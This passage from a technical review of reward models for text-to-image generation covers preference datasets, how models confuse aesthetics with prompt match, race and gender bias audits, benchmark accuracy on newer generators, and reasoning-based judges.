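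Votes on many pairs can separate the qualities that an overall vote combines, but only if those qualities vary independently. They often don't, because a better generator tends to make images that are both prettier and more accurate. Suppose the prettier image is also the more accurate one in 80% of pairs. A network that scores only prettiness, without using the prompt, will then predict 80% of the votes of people who care only about accuracy. Light and colour are probably easier for a network to learn than the number of boats, and once they predict most votes, training puts little pressure on the network to learn to count.

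How well a network can predict people's choices without seeing the prompt depends on the dataset. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* reports that on HPDv2, an aesthetic predictor, which never sees the prompt, matched 72.6% of choices, compared with 70.6% for ImageReward. On ImageRewardDB, the predictor matched 57.4% and ImageReward 65.1%. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.9% for such a predictor on Pick-a-Pic, which is no better than guessing. The high figure for HPDv2 fits its instructions, which put image quality before prompt match.

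The same predictor also matched 69.4% of judgements about which image fit the prompt better, in a dataset where annotators judged this separately. Either the prettier images did fit the prompt better, or their looks influenced the annotators' answers.

### One image, two prompts

Su and colleagues also tested existing reward models on pairs that share an image. A model passes a pair if it scores the image higher with the correct caption than with the wrong one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

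The captions come from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground's wrong captions rearrange the same elements, as in "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". WhatsUp tests positions, CV-Count tests counting, and one part of SugarCrepe swaps attributes between objects. The table compares the results with accuracy on ordinary votes.

| Model | ImageRewardDB votes | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Count | SugarCrepe swaps |
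|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 83.9% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 64.9% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 67.0% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 95.7% |

When a wrong caption adds something that isn't in the picture, the older reward models detect the error 82% to 96% of the time. They mostly fail when both captions mention the right things and differ only in arrangement, position or number.

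HPSv3 does better on those tasks, but much worse than the vision-language model in the last row. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 started from that model, and conclude that preference training raised its score on votes by 10 points but lowered its Winoground score by 16.5. However, Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on the earlier Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two versions.

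An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, avoids this problem. Su and colleagues trained it on ImageRewardDB and tested it before and after. Its accuracy on votes rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its average on the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Updating fewer of the network's weights, or blending the old weights with the new, did little to prevent the loss. Su and colleagues also tried training the model's probability of answering "Yes" to "Is this a good image of" the prompt, instead of adding a scoring layer. This preserved most of its visual understanding, but its accuracy on votes was 2 points lower.

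But a low score on the two-caption test doesn't by itself prove that a reward model would choose the wrong image. Ordinary preference pairs compare images for the same prompt, so they don't fix the constant added to each prompt's scores. A model could therefore rank the images for every prompt correctly and still score one caption higher than another whatever the image shows.

### Training on pairs that share an image

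Su and colleagues' remedy uses the same kind of pair for training. They split a reward model's score into two parts:

score(image, prompt) = a(image) + m(image, prompt)

Here a is the image's average score over all prompts, which covers general attractiveness, and m is the part of the score that depends on the prompt. In an ordinary pair, both a and m can differ between the two images, so the network can lower its loss by adjusting either. When both sides of a pair use the same image, a is the same for both, so the network can lower its loss only by learning m.

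Such pairs can be made without new votes. The researchers made wrong captions by swapping colours, changing a count by one, or turning "left" into "right". The new pairs made up 24% of the training mixture.

The resulting model predicted 66.3% of ImageRewardDB votes, the same share as the version trained without the new pairs. Its average on the visual tests rose from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost back to the level before preference training. WhatsUp improved from 73.2% to 92.2% and CV-Count from 59.0% to 71.7%, although the score on one test of spatial relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5%. Two reward models can therefore predict these votes equally well when one is much better at counting and judging positions.

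Differences between prompts cannot explain the results on MJ-Bench, which pairs images generated for the same prompt and uses human labels for which one fits it better. Training on the new pairs raised accuracy on this benchmark from 62.4% to 68.0%, and on counting from 66.1% to 75.0%, so the first model had been choosing the wrong image more often.

The improvement also helps in selecting images and training generators. GenEval is a benchmark of prompts that specify objects, colours, numbers and positions. When the new reward model picked the best of 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of its picks were correct, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3. With FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% were correct, and the next best model, plain CLIP, reached 75.7%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after being trained to raise the new model's score. When the training instead used the version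 of the reward model that lacked the shared-image pairs, accuracy fell from about 46% to 39%.

The images seem to have stayed about as attractive, with average aesthetic scores of 6.42 for both versions on one generator and 6.41 versus 6.50 on another. These scores came from the aesthetic predictor, so they are weaker evidence than human votes would be.

### Details the prompt didn't mention

An image nearly always shows more than its prompt describes. Ba and colleagues argue that reward models based on CLIP and BLIP penalise the extra content. They treat the similarity between an image and a text as roughly

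similarity ≈ shared information / √(information in text × information in image)

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. If the image also contains 5 other units, the similarity is 4 / √(4 × 9), or 0.67. If it contains 12 other units of texture, atmosphere and background, the similarity falls to 0.50, although the image matches the prompt just as well. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP compares learned vectors and doesn't measure information, but it shows why a model of caption matching might favour sparse images.

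To test this, the researchers had a language model add detail to prompts from Pick-a-Pic, then used newer generators to make 360,000 images from the longer prompts. They measured how often reward models, given the original short prompt, ranked these images above the ones Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen. CLIP did so 53% of the time, ImageReward 58%, HPSv2 72% and PickScore 75%.

Ba and colleagues count every other case as an error because they assume that the new image is always better. But nobody voted on these pairs. A longer prompt can add things the user didn't want, and some users may prefer the plainer picture. PickScore usually favours the detailed images. In a separate comparison on one generator, elaborating the prompts lowered PickScore's average only from 22.03 to 22.01, while CLIP's fell from 0.340 to 0.326. So there is fairly good evidence that CLIP penalises detail, but only weak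 evidence that PickScore does.

Their alternative uses two scores. The ICT (image-contained-text) score measures how much of the prompt the image contains. Its training labels rise with CLIP similarity up to a threshold and then stay at the maximum, so further detail doesn't lower them. The HP (high-preference) score depends only on the image. The two are multiplied, so attractiveness can't fully make up for a poor match to the prompt.

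The combined score ranked the new images first in 100% of cases, but its training data had that ranking built in, so it could have done this just by recognising the newer generators' style. Its accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's real votes was 66.4%, compared with 74.8% for PickScore. However, it did better than PickScore as a training target. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred those from a generator trained on the combined score to the original generator's 67% of the time, and to those from a generator trained on PickScore 71% of the time.

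### Which qualities go with a high overall rating

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators. They rated each pair on overall quality as well as on aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present.

The overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. People may still care about missing objects, because this attribute had little chance to affect the result if both images usually contained everything. The same person also gave all seven ratings for a pair, so a generally appealing image may have received higher ratings for anatomy or style than it deserved.

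Parthasarathy and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two vision-language models from 2024, the same questions. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with people's, close to PickScore's 0.50. But its ratings of the separate attributes were almost unrelated to one another, unlike people's, and Claude's overall ratings depended heavily on whether the requested objects were present. A model can therefore agree with people overall for partly different reasons, and the agreement may not hold for different images.

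The two models were particularly weak at judging anatomy. When asked whether the joints of computer-rendered bodies were normal or impossible, a person was right 78% of the time and the models about 52%. The models tended to call running or kicking figures impossible. Newer models may do better, but a judge with this fault would push a generator towards images of people standing still.

### Asking about each quality separately

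The direct solution is to collect more than one answer per pair, as HPDv3++ does for prompt match and aesthetics. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* had annotators rate both images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail quality, match to the prompt and overall quality. Detail quality covers fine texture as well as distorted faces and limbs, so it is close to technical quality.

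The paper's reward model, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), gives a separate score for each question. Each question has a list of words, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics or "quantity" and "position" for prompt match. The network compares this list with the prompt, masks the prompt words that seem irrelevant, and scores the image against the rest.

| Reward model | Overall | Aesthetics | Prompt match | Detail |
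|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

PickScore predicts the overall choice better than the two specialised models, but it is clearly less accurate than the aesthetics model on aesthetics and the prompt-match model on prompt match. Its single score is used for all four questions. It does worst on detail, and more suitable data alone doesn't fix this, since a network with PickScore's design reached only 57.5% on detail after training on the new dataset without the word lists.

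MPS treats overall quality as a fourth question with its own labels, so it never shows how much each of the other three contributes. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, make the contributions explicit. Annotators answered 61 yes-or-no questions about each of 48,000 images, covering composition, quality, fidelity, safety and match to the prompt. The researchers trained a vision-language model to answer these questions for new images. The score is then a weighted sum,

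score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". To find the weights, they ran a logistic regression on 44,000 preference pairs, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the score restricted to a sum of known parts. Suppose refined details have a weight of 0.5 and correct hands a weight of 0.8. If one image has only the refined details and the other only the correct hands, the second leads by 0.3 and should win 57% of votes.

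This openness reduces accuracy only slightly. VisionReward predicted 81.7% of choices on HPDv2, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2 and 83.5% for MPS. On a new test of 500 pairs, it reached 59.5% with ties left out, about two points more than PickScore, but the test is too small to establish that lead. The weights also depend on the instructions given to annotators. All 44,000 pairs came from HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB, where prompt match usually ranked below image quality, so a low weight for prompt match may reflect those instructions.

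### Whether every prompt can have the same weights

VisionReward uses one set of weights for all prompts, which often does no harm. For example, if neither image contains a person, the answers about hands are the same for both and do not affect the comparison.

Giving a quality the same weight for every prompt can pick the wrong image when that quality matters more for some prompts than for others. Suppose image A spells its text correctly, while image B misspells it but is prettier by 1.5 points. In a poster, correct spelling might be worth 2 points, so A should win by 0.5. On a shop sign in the background of a street scene, it might be worth 0.5, so B should win by 1. An average weight of 1.25 for spelling gives B a lead of 0.25 in both cases, which is the wrong result for the poster. Some weights should even switch between positive and negative. Blur is a fault in a product photograph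 but not when the prompt asks for a blurred background, and a prompt may ask for a deliberately ugly picture.

Weights that depend on the prompt would fix this in principle, but estimating them would require enough votes on each kind of prompt, and VisionReward's experiments don't test them. Rubric rewards, which check an image against written criteria, are another option. An ordinary reward model can already learn that spelling matters more in posters, because it computes its score from both the prompt and the image, but nobody can directly see what it has learned.

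A weighted sum also lets strength on any dimension make up for weakness on any other. When training generators, Xu and colleagues therefore keep only pairs in which one sample is at least as good as the other on every dimension. That sample then scores at least as high whatever the weights, as long as none is negative. Of 5,270 pairs of generated videos they selected by total score alone, 1,456 (28%) failed this condition.

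Training on the unfiltered pairs raised the video generator's total score but lowered its prompt-match score from 1.733 to 1.697. Training on filtered pairs raised prompt match to 1.766 and also gave a slightly higher total. All of these scores came from VisionReward, so the comparison shows only an improvement on VisionReward's own measure. The filter also discards every pair that involves a trade-off, and those are the pairs that show how much of one quality people would give up for another.

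### Who the image shows

None of these question lists covers whether an annotator reacted to a person's race or gender, and people may not be aware of such reactions. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the scores from PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and VQAScore (a measure of prompt match). They used three datasets of matched images, which are similar except for the race and gender of the people shown. They scored each set of matched images with the same prompt, such as "A photo of a doctor" or "A photo of a dishonest person".

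For each prompt, the researchers fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × race × gender + error

They first rescaled each model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1. A β₂ of 0.5 would mean that images of women score half a standard deviation higher than images of men.

Occupations accounted for about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, averaged over the reward models. The gaps followed the American labour market, with men's faces scoring higher for jobs done mostly by men and women's faces higher for jobs done mostly by women. However, men's faces also scored higher for many jobs in which women are the majority, while the reverse didn't happen. The effect was weaker in images with a uniform or a workplace in the background, which gave the models other evidence of the occupation.

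HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering words such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive words but much lower for negative ones. Images that differ in race or gender always differ in other ways too, and Magid and colleagues acknowledge differences in earrings, facial hair and backgrounds. Such details could explain a gap on one pair, but they are less likely to explain the same ranking across three datasets.

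The second part of the audit measured the effects of using the scores to improve an image. The method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its starting noise over 100 steps to raise the score. The prompts named an occupation but no race or gender. For comparison, the researchers also optimised a simple measure of fine detail that uses no training data.

| Score being raised | Asian, Black and Latino people who became White | Women who became men | Men who became women |
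|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89% | 16% | 13% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 39% | 10% |
| CLIP | 36% | 26% | 13% |
| PickScore | 21% | 11% | 12% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 20% | 8% | 6% |
| Fine detail, for comparison | 20% | 9% | 3% |

The first column averages the rates for the three groups. An automatic classifier labeled race and gender by comparing each image with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, so it may have counted changes in lighting as changes in race. The comparison row shows roughly how often such errors and random changes occur. The shifts for HPSv2 and ImageReward are very large compared with that row, while PickScore's shift in race is close to it.

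PickScore had a different bias. When prompts specified a man or a woman in everyday situations, raising the images' PickScore increased the share that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. That share rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The audit doesn't show how much of this bias comes from voters. CLIP already shifts people towards White without any preference training. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from CLIP, but one has a much stronger shift and the other a weaker one, so training on votes may either strengthen or weaken the bias. However, the rates aren't strictly comparable because the optimisation used a different strength for each score.

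### Position, size and speed

The way a website presents two images may also affect the vote. If people tend to favour the image on the left, the simplest correction is to add a constant γ to its lead:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(left) − s(right) + γ)))

With a γ of 0.3, the left of two equally good images wins 57% of the time. Showing each image on the left half the time removes this advantage from the ranking and barely changes the size of the leads. An image with a lead of 1 wins 79% of votes on the left and 67% on the right, an average of 72.7%, compared with 73.1% if position had no effect. Ba and colleagues randomised the order in their study of 300 prompts for this or a similar reason.

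Showing images in random order doesn't correct for every annotator habit. Pick-a-Pic carries the winning image over to the next comparison, so a tendency to stick with the familiar image, or to try the new one, would appear in the scores as a difference in quality. Image size could also affect the votes. The images behind MPS range from 512 by 512 pixels to 1,366 by 768, and size partly depends on the generator. If annotators favour larger images, the reward model may assign higher scores to the style of the generators that produce them.

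The preference datasets provide little direct evidence about how strong these effects are. Kirstain and colleagues' pilot of different layouts doesn't show whether the layout changed which images won. How quickly people vote probably matters too, because they can take in colour and light at a glance but have to read the prompt and count to notice a second boat. Side-by-side viewing may instead draw attention to small differences that nobody would notice in an image on its own, which is how most people eventually see it. Showing the same pairs for two seconds and for twenty, and side by side as well as one after the other, would measure the effects of viewing time and layout.

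## Accuracy on images from newer generators

A reward model soon has to score images unlike the ones people voted on, which is called distribution shift. PickScore was trained on preferences between images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and similar generators, and those images often had malformed hands or smeared faces. Current generators make such mistakes less often, so a choice between two of their images may depend on lettering, skin texture or the number of objects.

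### Three tests of accuracy

Published accuracy figures come from three kinds of test:

- Held-out pairs come from the training dataset, but the researchers set them aside before training. The generators, annotators and instructions stay the same.
- Pairs from another dataset bring different annotators and instructions as well as different images. A drop in accuracy may mean only that people were answering a different question.
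- Pairs from later generators show images that nobody could have voted on when the training data was collected. Developers who score a new generator's output rely on this kind of accuracy.

Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's network on one older dataset at a time and tested each version on all four, which separates the first two tests well:

| Training data | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
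|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| HPSv3's full mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Each of the first three versions beats the other two at predicting preferences in the dataset it was trained on, by 6 points on Pick-a-Pic but only about 2 on HPDv2. None of them predicts preferences well on HPDv3, which adds newer generators and high-quality photographs. The version trained on the full mixture does at least ten points better there, partly because the mixture includes HPDv3's own training pairs and partly because it is larger.

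Differences of a few points between papers are not very reliable. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the released HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic's test set with the official procedure and got 65.1%, compared with the 72.8% reported elsewhere. If the lower figure is right, HPSv3 predicts these votes less accurately than PickScore (70.5%), despite training on 350,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs.

### Results on newer benchmarks

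*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes 1,000 pairs of images from generators ranging from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. All of these generators are newer than PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, and most are absent from HPSv3's training data. GenAI-Bench, from 2024, has about 1,700 pairs from a public voting site. It tests the 2023 reward models on later images, but it doesn't do so for HPSv3.

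*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several reward models on both. The table combines its results with those of Hu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and *HPSv3++*. An asterisk means that the model, or the model it started from, was trained on that dataset's training pairs.

| Reward model | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
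| ImageReward | 65.1%* | 61.1% | 58.6% | – | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5%* | 65.6% | 70.0% | 57.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8%* | 72.8%* | 76.9%* | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| HPSv3++ | 66.0%* | 70.5%* | 86.7%* | 76.3% | – |

Hu and colleagues chose pairs that are hard for machines, which helps explain the low scores in the last column, where guessing would score 50%. Nine AI models judged every candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. They then dropped pairs on which their three human annotators were divided or undecided. On the remaining image pairs, annotators agreed 95.3% of the time, so disagreement between people explains little of the error.

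This selection lowers accuracy even on images from generators the reward model was trained on. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of the easy half of a dataset and 60% of the hard half. It scores 77.5% overall, but 60% once the easy half is removed. HPSv3's fall from 76.9% to 60.2% therefore can't be attributed to newer generators alone.

Unclear labels lower accuracy too. Kan and colleagues found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench and asked three experts to judge its pairs again. On the pairs where all three agreed with the original vote, HPSv3 scored 81.0%, ten points higher than on the full set.

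Comparing models on the same pairs avoids some of these problems. HPSv3 beats HPSv2 by 11.6 points on HPDv3 but by only 2.1 on GenAI-Bench and 5.2 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so much of its advantage seems to be specific to HPDv3. With 1,000 pairs, each figure on Multimodal RewardBench 2 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the three 2023 models there is uncertain.

### Easy pairs and pairs from one generator

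A pair of images is easy to judge when one generator is much better than the other. On the 12,000 prompts of Ma and colleagues' benchmark, HPSv3 gives images from Kolors an average score of 10.55, FLUX.1-dev 10.43 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 −0.24. Kolors's lead of 0.12 over FLUX.1-dev corresponds to a 53% chance of winning, while its lead of almost 11 over Stable Diffusion 2.0 makes a win practically certain.

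A reward model can rank pairs of this second kind correctly just by recognising the look of an old generator. This shortcut is often available in HPDv3, which contains about 100,000 images from seven generators dating from 2022 or earlier, including GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.1. These generators appear in both the training and the test data.

Recognising generators helps much less on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026). Its supplement lists how often each generator won its comparisons, from 60.4% for GPT-Image-1 down to 36.8% for FLUX. If we treat these as win rates against an average opponent, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that GPT-Image-1 would beat FLUX about 72% of the time. The top four generators' win rates are within about 6 points of one another, so knowing which of them made an image does little to predict which image people chose.

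When both images come from the same generator, a judge cannot use the generator's reputation to choose between them. Hu and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with people less often on such pairs than on pairs from different generators, by up to 12 points. Picking the best of several images, or training a generator on a reward model's scores, usually means comparing images from one generator, so high accuracy on pairs from different generators can overstate how useful the reward model is for either task.

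### Votes on a single strong generator

In HPDv3++, a dataset published in June 2026, both images in every pair come from the same generator. Its developers collected about 185,000 prompts, roughly 31% of them in Chinese, and made six images for each with Qwen-Image. *HPSv3++* reports that annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetics. Each choice of best and worst became one preference pair, and groups whose images looked equally good were left out.

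The best and worst images in a group differ more in quality than two picked at random. If quality within a group follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of six differ by 2.5 standard deviations on average, while two random images differ by 1.1. Accuracy on HPDv3++, which pairs the best with the worst, should therefore be higher than accuracy on arbitrary pairs from Qwen-Image.

The aesthetic label also covers more than aesthetics. The instructions mention composition, lighting and colour, but also anatomy, unreadable text, fake logos and over-smoothed skin. Annotators could not choose an image with a severe structural error as the best. Much of what the label measures is technical quality, so a reward model may predict the label well by finding defects.

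Training had two stages. The developers first moved HPSv3 to a newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained it on the new pairs. To keep what it had learned before, they computed two gradients at each step. A gradient is the direction in which to change the network's weights, and here one came from the new pairs and one from HPDv3. If the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the new one:

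g_used = g_new − (g_new · g_old / |g_old|²) g_old

The second stage makes the score also depend on an estimate of the generator's ability and on how far the generator has progressed in reinforcement learning. A small network called the capability encoder infers the ability estimate from the images, and the developer supplies the training progress. Both inputs adjust how the final layers turn image features into a score. Images in the same training group share one ability estimate, so an image's score can depend on the other images in its group, unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry score.

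| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++ aesthetics | HPDv3++ text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 moved to Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After stage 1 | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After stage 2 (HPSv3++) | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The second and third rows use the same underlying model, so the difference between them shows the effect of the new votes. The votes raised accuracy by 7.5 points on aesthetics and 12.4 on text-following, but lowered it by about 1 point on HPDv3.

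The jump to 86.7% on HPDv3 in stage 2 is harder to interpret. The only votes in that stage were aesthetic votes on Qwen-Image. Stage 2 also used images without votes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, and its loss included a ranking of images from different generators. If this ranking puts stronger generators first, the model learns to favor their images, which works well on HPDv3 because most pairs there also come from different generators.

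That can't be the whole explanation. HPDv3 accuracy reached only 77.8% when the developers first trained the capability encoder to recognise generators and then froze it, compared with the 86.7% from an encoder that started from random weights and learned with the rest of the model. Text-following also rose by 8 points in stage 2, where every image comes from Qwen-Image, without any new text-following votes. The ablations don't show why.

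The best evidence that HPSv3++ works beyond its own data is its 76.3% accuracy on GenAI-Bench, 5.5 points above HPSv3 in the same comparison. It does slightly worse than HPSv3 on ImageRewardDB and Pick-a-Pic. However, GenAI-Bench predates Qwen-Image, and the paper reports no accuracy on votes on images from a newer generator. The paper acknowledges that HPSv3++ may not adapt properly to generators outside the four it has seen.

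### What the label filter does to the results

Filtering reduced HPDv3++ from about 164,000 to 117,000 aesthetic pairs and from 145,000 to 95,000 text-following pairs. Some were lost when bad prompts and duplicates were removed, and the rest were dropped because HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B both disagreed with the human label.

The filter removed only labels that HPSv3 had predicted wrongly, so it can only raise HPSv3's measured accuracy. If the filter accounted for the entire fall in aesthetic pairs, HPSv3 would have been right on about 87,000 of the original 164,000, or 53%, which is close to guessing. The true figure probably lies between that and the reported 74.5%.

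The table above suggests that the effect is large. Moving HPSv3 to Qwen3-VL made it slightly more accurate on HPDv3 but 7.3 points less accurate on HPDv3++ aesthetics. It is more likely that the filter removed the original model's mistakes and kept many of the new version's than that the model suddenly lost skill. The comparison between HPSv3 and HPSv3++ on this test is therefore unfair to HPSv3++ in one respect. But HPSv3++ also benefits, because it descends from one of the filter's judges and uses a smaller model from the same family as the other judge.

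The filter doesn't distinguish careless clicks from unusual tastes, and it underrepresents unusual tastes more than the accuracy figures suggest. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a smooth, polished image to a grainy one, and both automatic judges prefer the polished image in 80% of such pairs. The filter then removes 80% of the votes for grain. If it removes none of the votes for polish, the polished image's share rises from 70% to 92%, and its lead in fitted score rises from 0.85 to 2.46. A reward model trained on these votes will treat the minority taste as almost nonexistent, and will score higher on the test set as a result.

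### Whether bunched scores are a sign of unfamiliar images

Stage 2 is based partly on an observation about spread, the standard deviation of the scores for a group of images with the same prompt. The original HPSv3 had an average spread of 3.53 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a familiar generator, and 2.79 on Qwen-Image, an unfamiliar one. After stage 1, the figures were 3.65 and 5.63, respectively. *HPSv3++* concludes that spread is a reliable indicator of familiarity, and stage 2 rewards the model for increasing the spread.

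Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model on the older images in ImageRewardDB to assign absolute scores. It gave most modern images the maximum score and could hardly distinguish them. A reward model that has learned mainly to detect gross defects may likewise be unable to distinguish two images without such defects.

But scores should also bunch together when the images are similar in quality. For a given prompt, a weak generator may produce one good image and three broken ones, while a strong generator produces four good ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, small score differences are correct if people's votes would be nearly even. The comparison covers only two generators, with 500 groups each, and doesn't check whether people found the Qwen-Image groups harder to separate.

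The doubling of the score spread on Qwen-Image images after stage 1 is also weak evidence. The loss pushes the winner's and loser's scores apart, and all the new pairs came from Qwen-Image, so the spread would tend to grow even if the model learned the wrong details.

Later results in the paper fit the proposed rule badly. By the end of stage 2, HPSv3++ had trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image, but their spreads were 0.72, 1.24 and 0.99 when the training-progress input was zero. Raising that input to its maximum increased the spreads to 1.05, 1.60 and 1.21, even though the images were the same and familiarity had not changed.

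The developers also trained the stage 1 model to change the spread directly. Increasing the spread did not noticeably improve accuracy on HPDv3, which stayed at about 77.5%, but reducing it lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%. Testing whether spread predicts accuracy would require votes on images from many generators, with comparisons among pairs that people find equally easy. Until then, a sudden drop in spread is a good reason to collect some votes, but it can't reliably replace them.

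### Larger models and newer votes

A stronger underlying model improves accuracy on familiar data, but a newer design alone isn't enough. When Ma and colleagues replaced HPSv3's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with the 2-billion-parameter version, accuracy on HPDv3 fell to 66.3%, less than 3 points above CLIP. On ImageRewardDB, the smaller version did worse than CLIP. Moving HPSv3 from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL added less than a point on HPDv3. The filter makes the Qwen3-VL version's result on Qwen-Image hard to interpret.

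New votes on a generator's images are more certain to help with that generator than with the next one, which will have its own style and faults. Votes on several strong generators should be safer than the same number on one, although the HPDv3++ experiments don't test this.

### Judges that reason before choosing

Some newer reward models write out an analysis of both images before choosing one. Four of the models that Kan and colleagues tested use versions of the same 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, which makes their results useful to compare.

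| Model | GenAI-Bench | Expert-verified subset | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no preference training | 63.3% | 70.7% | 66.3% |
| UnifiedReward | 69.2% | 72.8% | 57.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.8% | 81.7% | 65.5% |
| RubricRM | 74.1% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 73.9% | 84.8% | 74.4% |

UnifiedReward does better than the untrained model on GenAI-Bench but worse on the newer images. Preference training may have taught it what people prefer among older images while weakening abilities that the newer pairs require, much as Su and colleagues found for counting and spatial relations. But the untrained model also reasoned before answering, so training is not the only difference between the two rows. UnifiedReward-Think, which adds explicit reasoning, recovers almost all of the loss.

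RubricRM writes a list of criteria for the prompt, with weights that add up to 1. It then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion and chooses the one with the higher weighted total. The weights can change from prompt to prompt, unlike VisionReward's. To create training examples, Kan and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro each pair and the human choice, and had it write criteria and scores that led to that choice. Training on these examples raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 66.9% (the untrained model's figure differs slightly between their tables) to 70.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 72.0%.

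Those gains may not all carry over to unseen generators. RubricRM's 31,835 training pairs include new images from ten generators, including GPT-Image, and a GPT-Image model also appears in the benchmark. The new pairs were also unusually clear, because three experts had to agree on the winner and the scores had to differ by more than 5 points out of 10.

Gambashidze and colleagues give a cleaner test of later generators. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about 16% of HPDv2's pairs, all from older generators, and tested it on votes about images from FLUX, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the right image, even if its reasoning favours the other one. To discourage this, the researchers gave the reasoning, without the final answer, to a frozen copy of the original model, which they call the listener. If the listener gives the correct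 image a probability p, the reward is

reward = format + 0.5 × correct + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

where "format" and "correct" are each 1 or 0. A properly formatted correct answer earns 1.7 if its reasoning brings the listener to 90%, but only 1.5 if the listener remains at 50% or below.

On the 5,139 pairs with the clearest votes, the listener raised accuracy from 72% to 76% (each ±1.2 points). On ImageRewardDB, it added only 0.2 points. The benefit was much larger on newer generators, so a test on older images alone would not have shown it.

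The reasoning seems to matter. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed sentence, the listener-trained model's accuracy fell to 70%, while the ordinary model's stayed at about 73%. But the improvement applies to pairs where a clear majority of raters agreed, and 8.3% of the listener-trained model's answers still contradicted its reasoning, down from 10.1%. The generators in the test date from 2023 and 2024, so we still don't know how well the method would work on today's images.

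### Using a generator's own features

Yang and colleagues built DiT-Reward on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, instead of a vision-language model. They reason that a generator must already represent composition, realism and the match between text and image to produce a convincing picture. DiT-Reward adds a tiny amount of noise to the image, since the generator learned from noisy inputs. It then runs the image and prompt through the generator once, averages the internal features at four layers and converts them into a score with a small network. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

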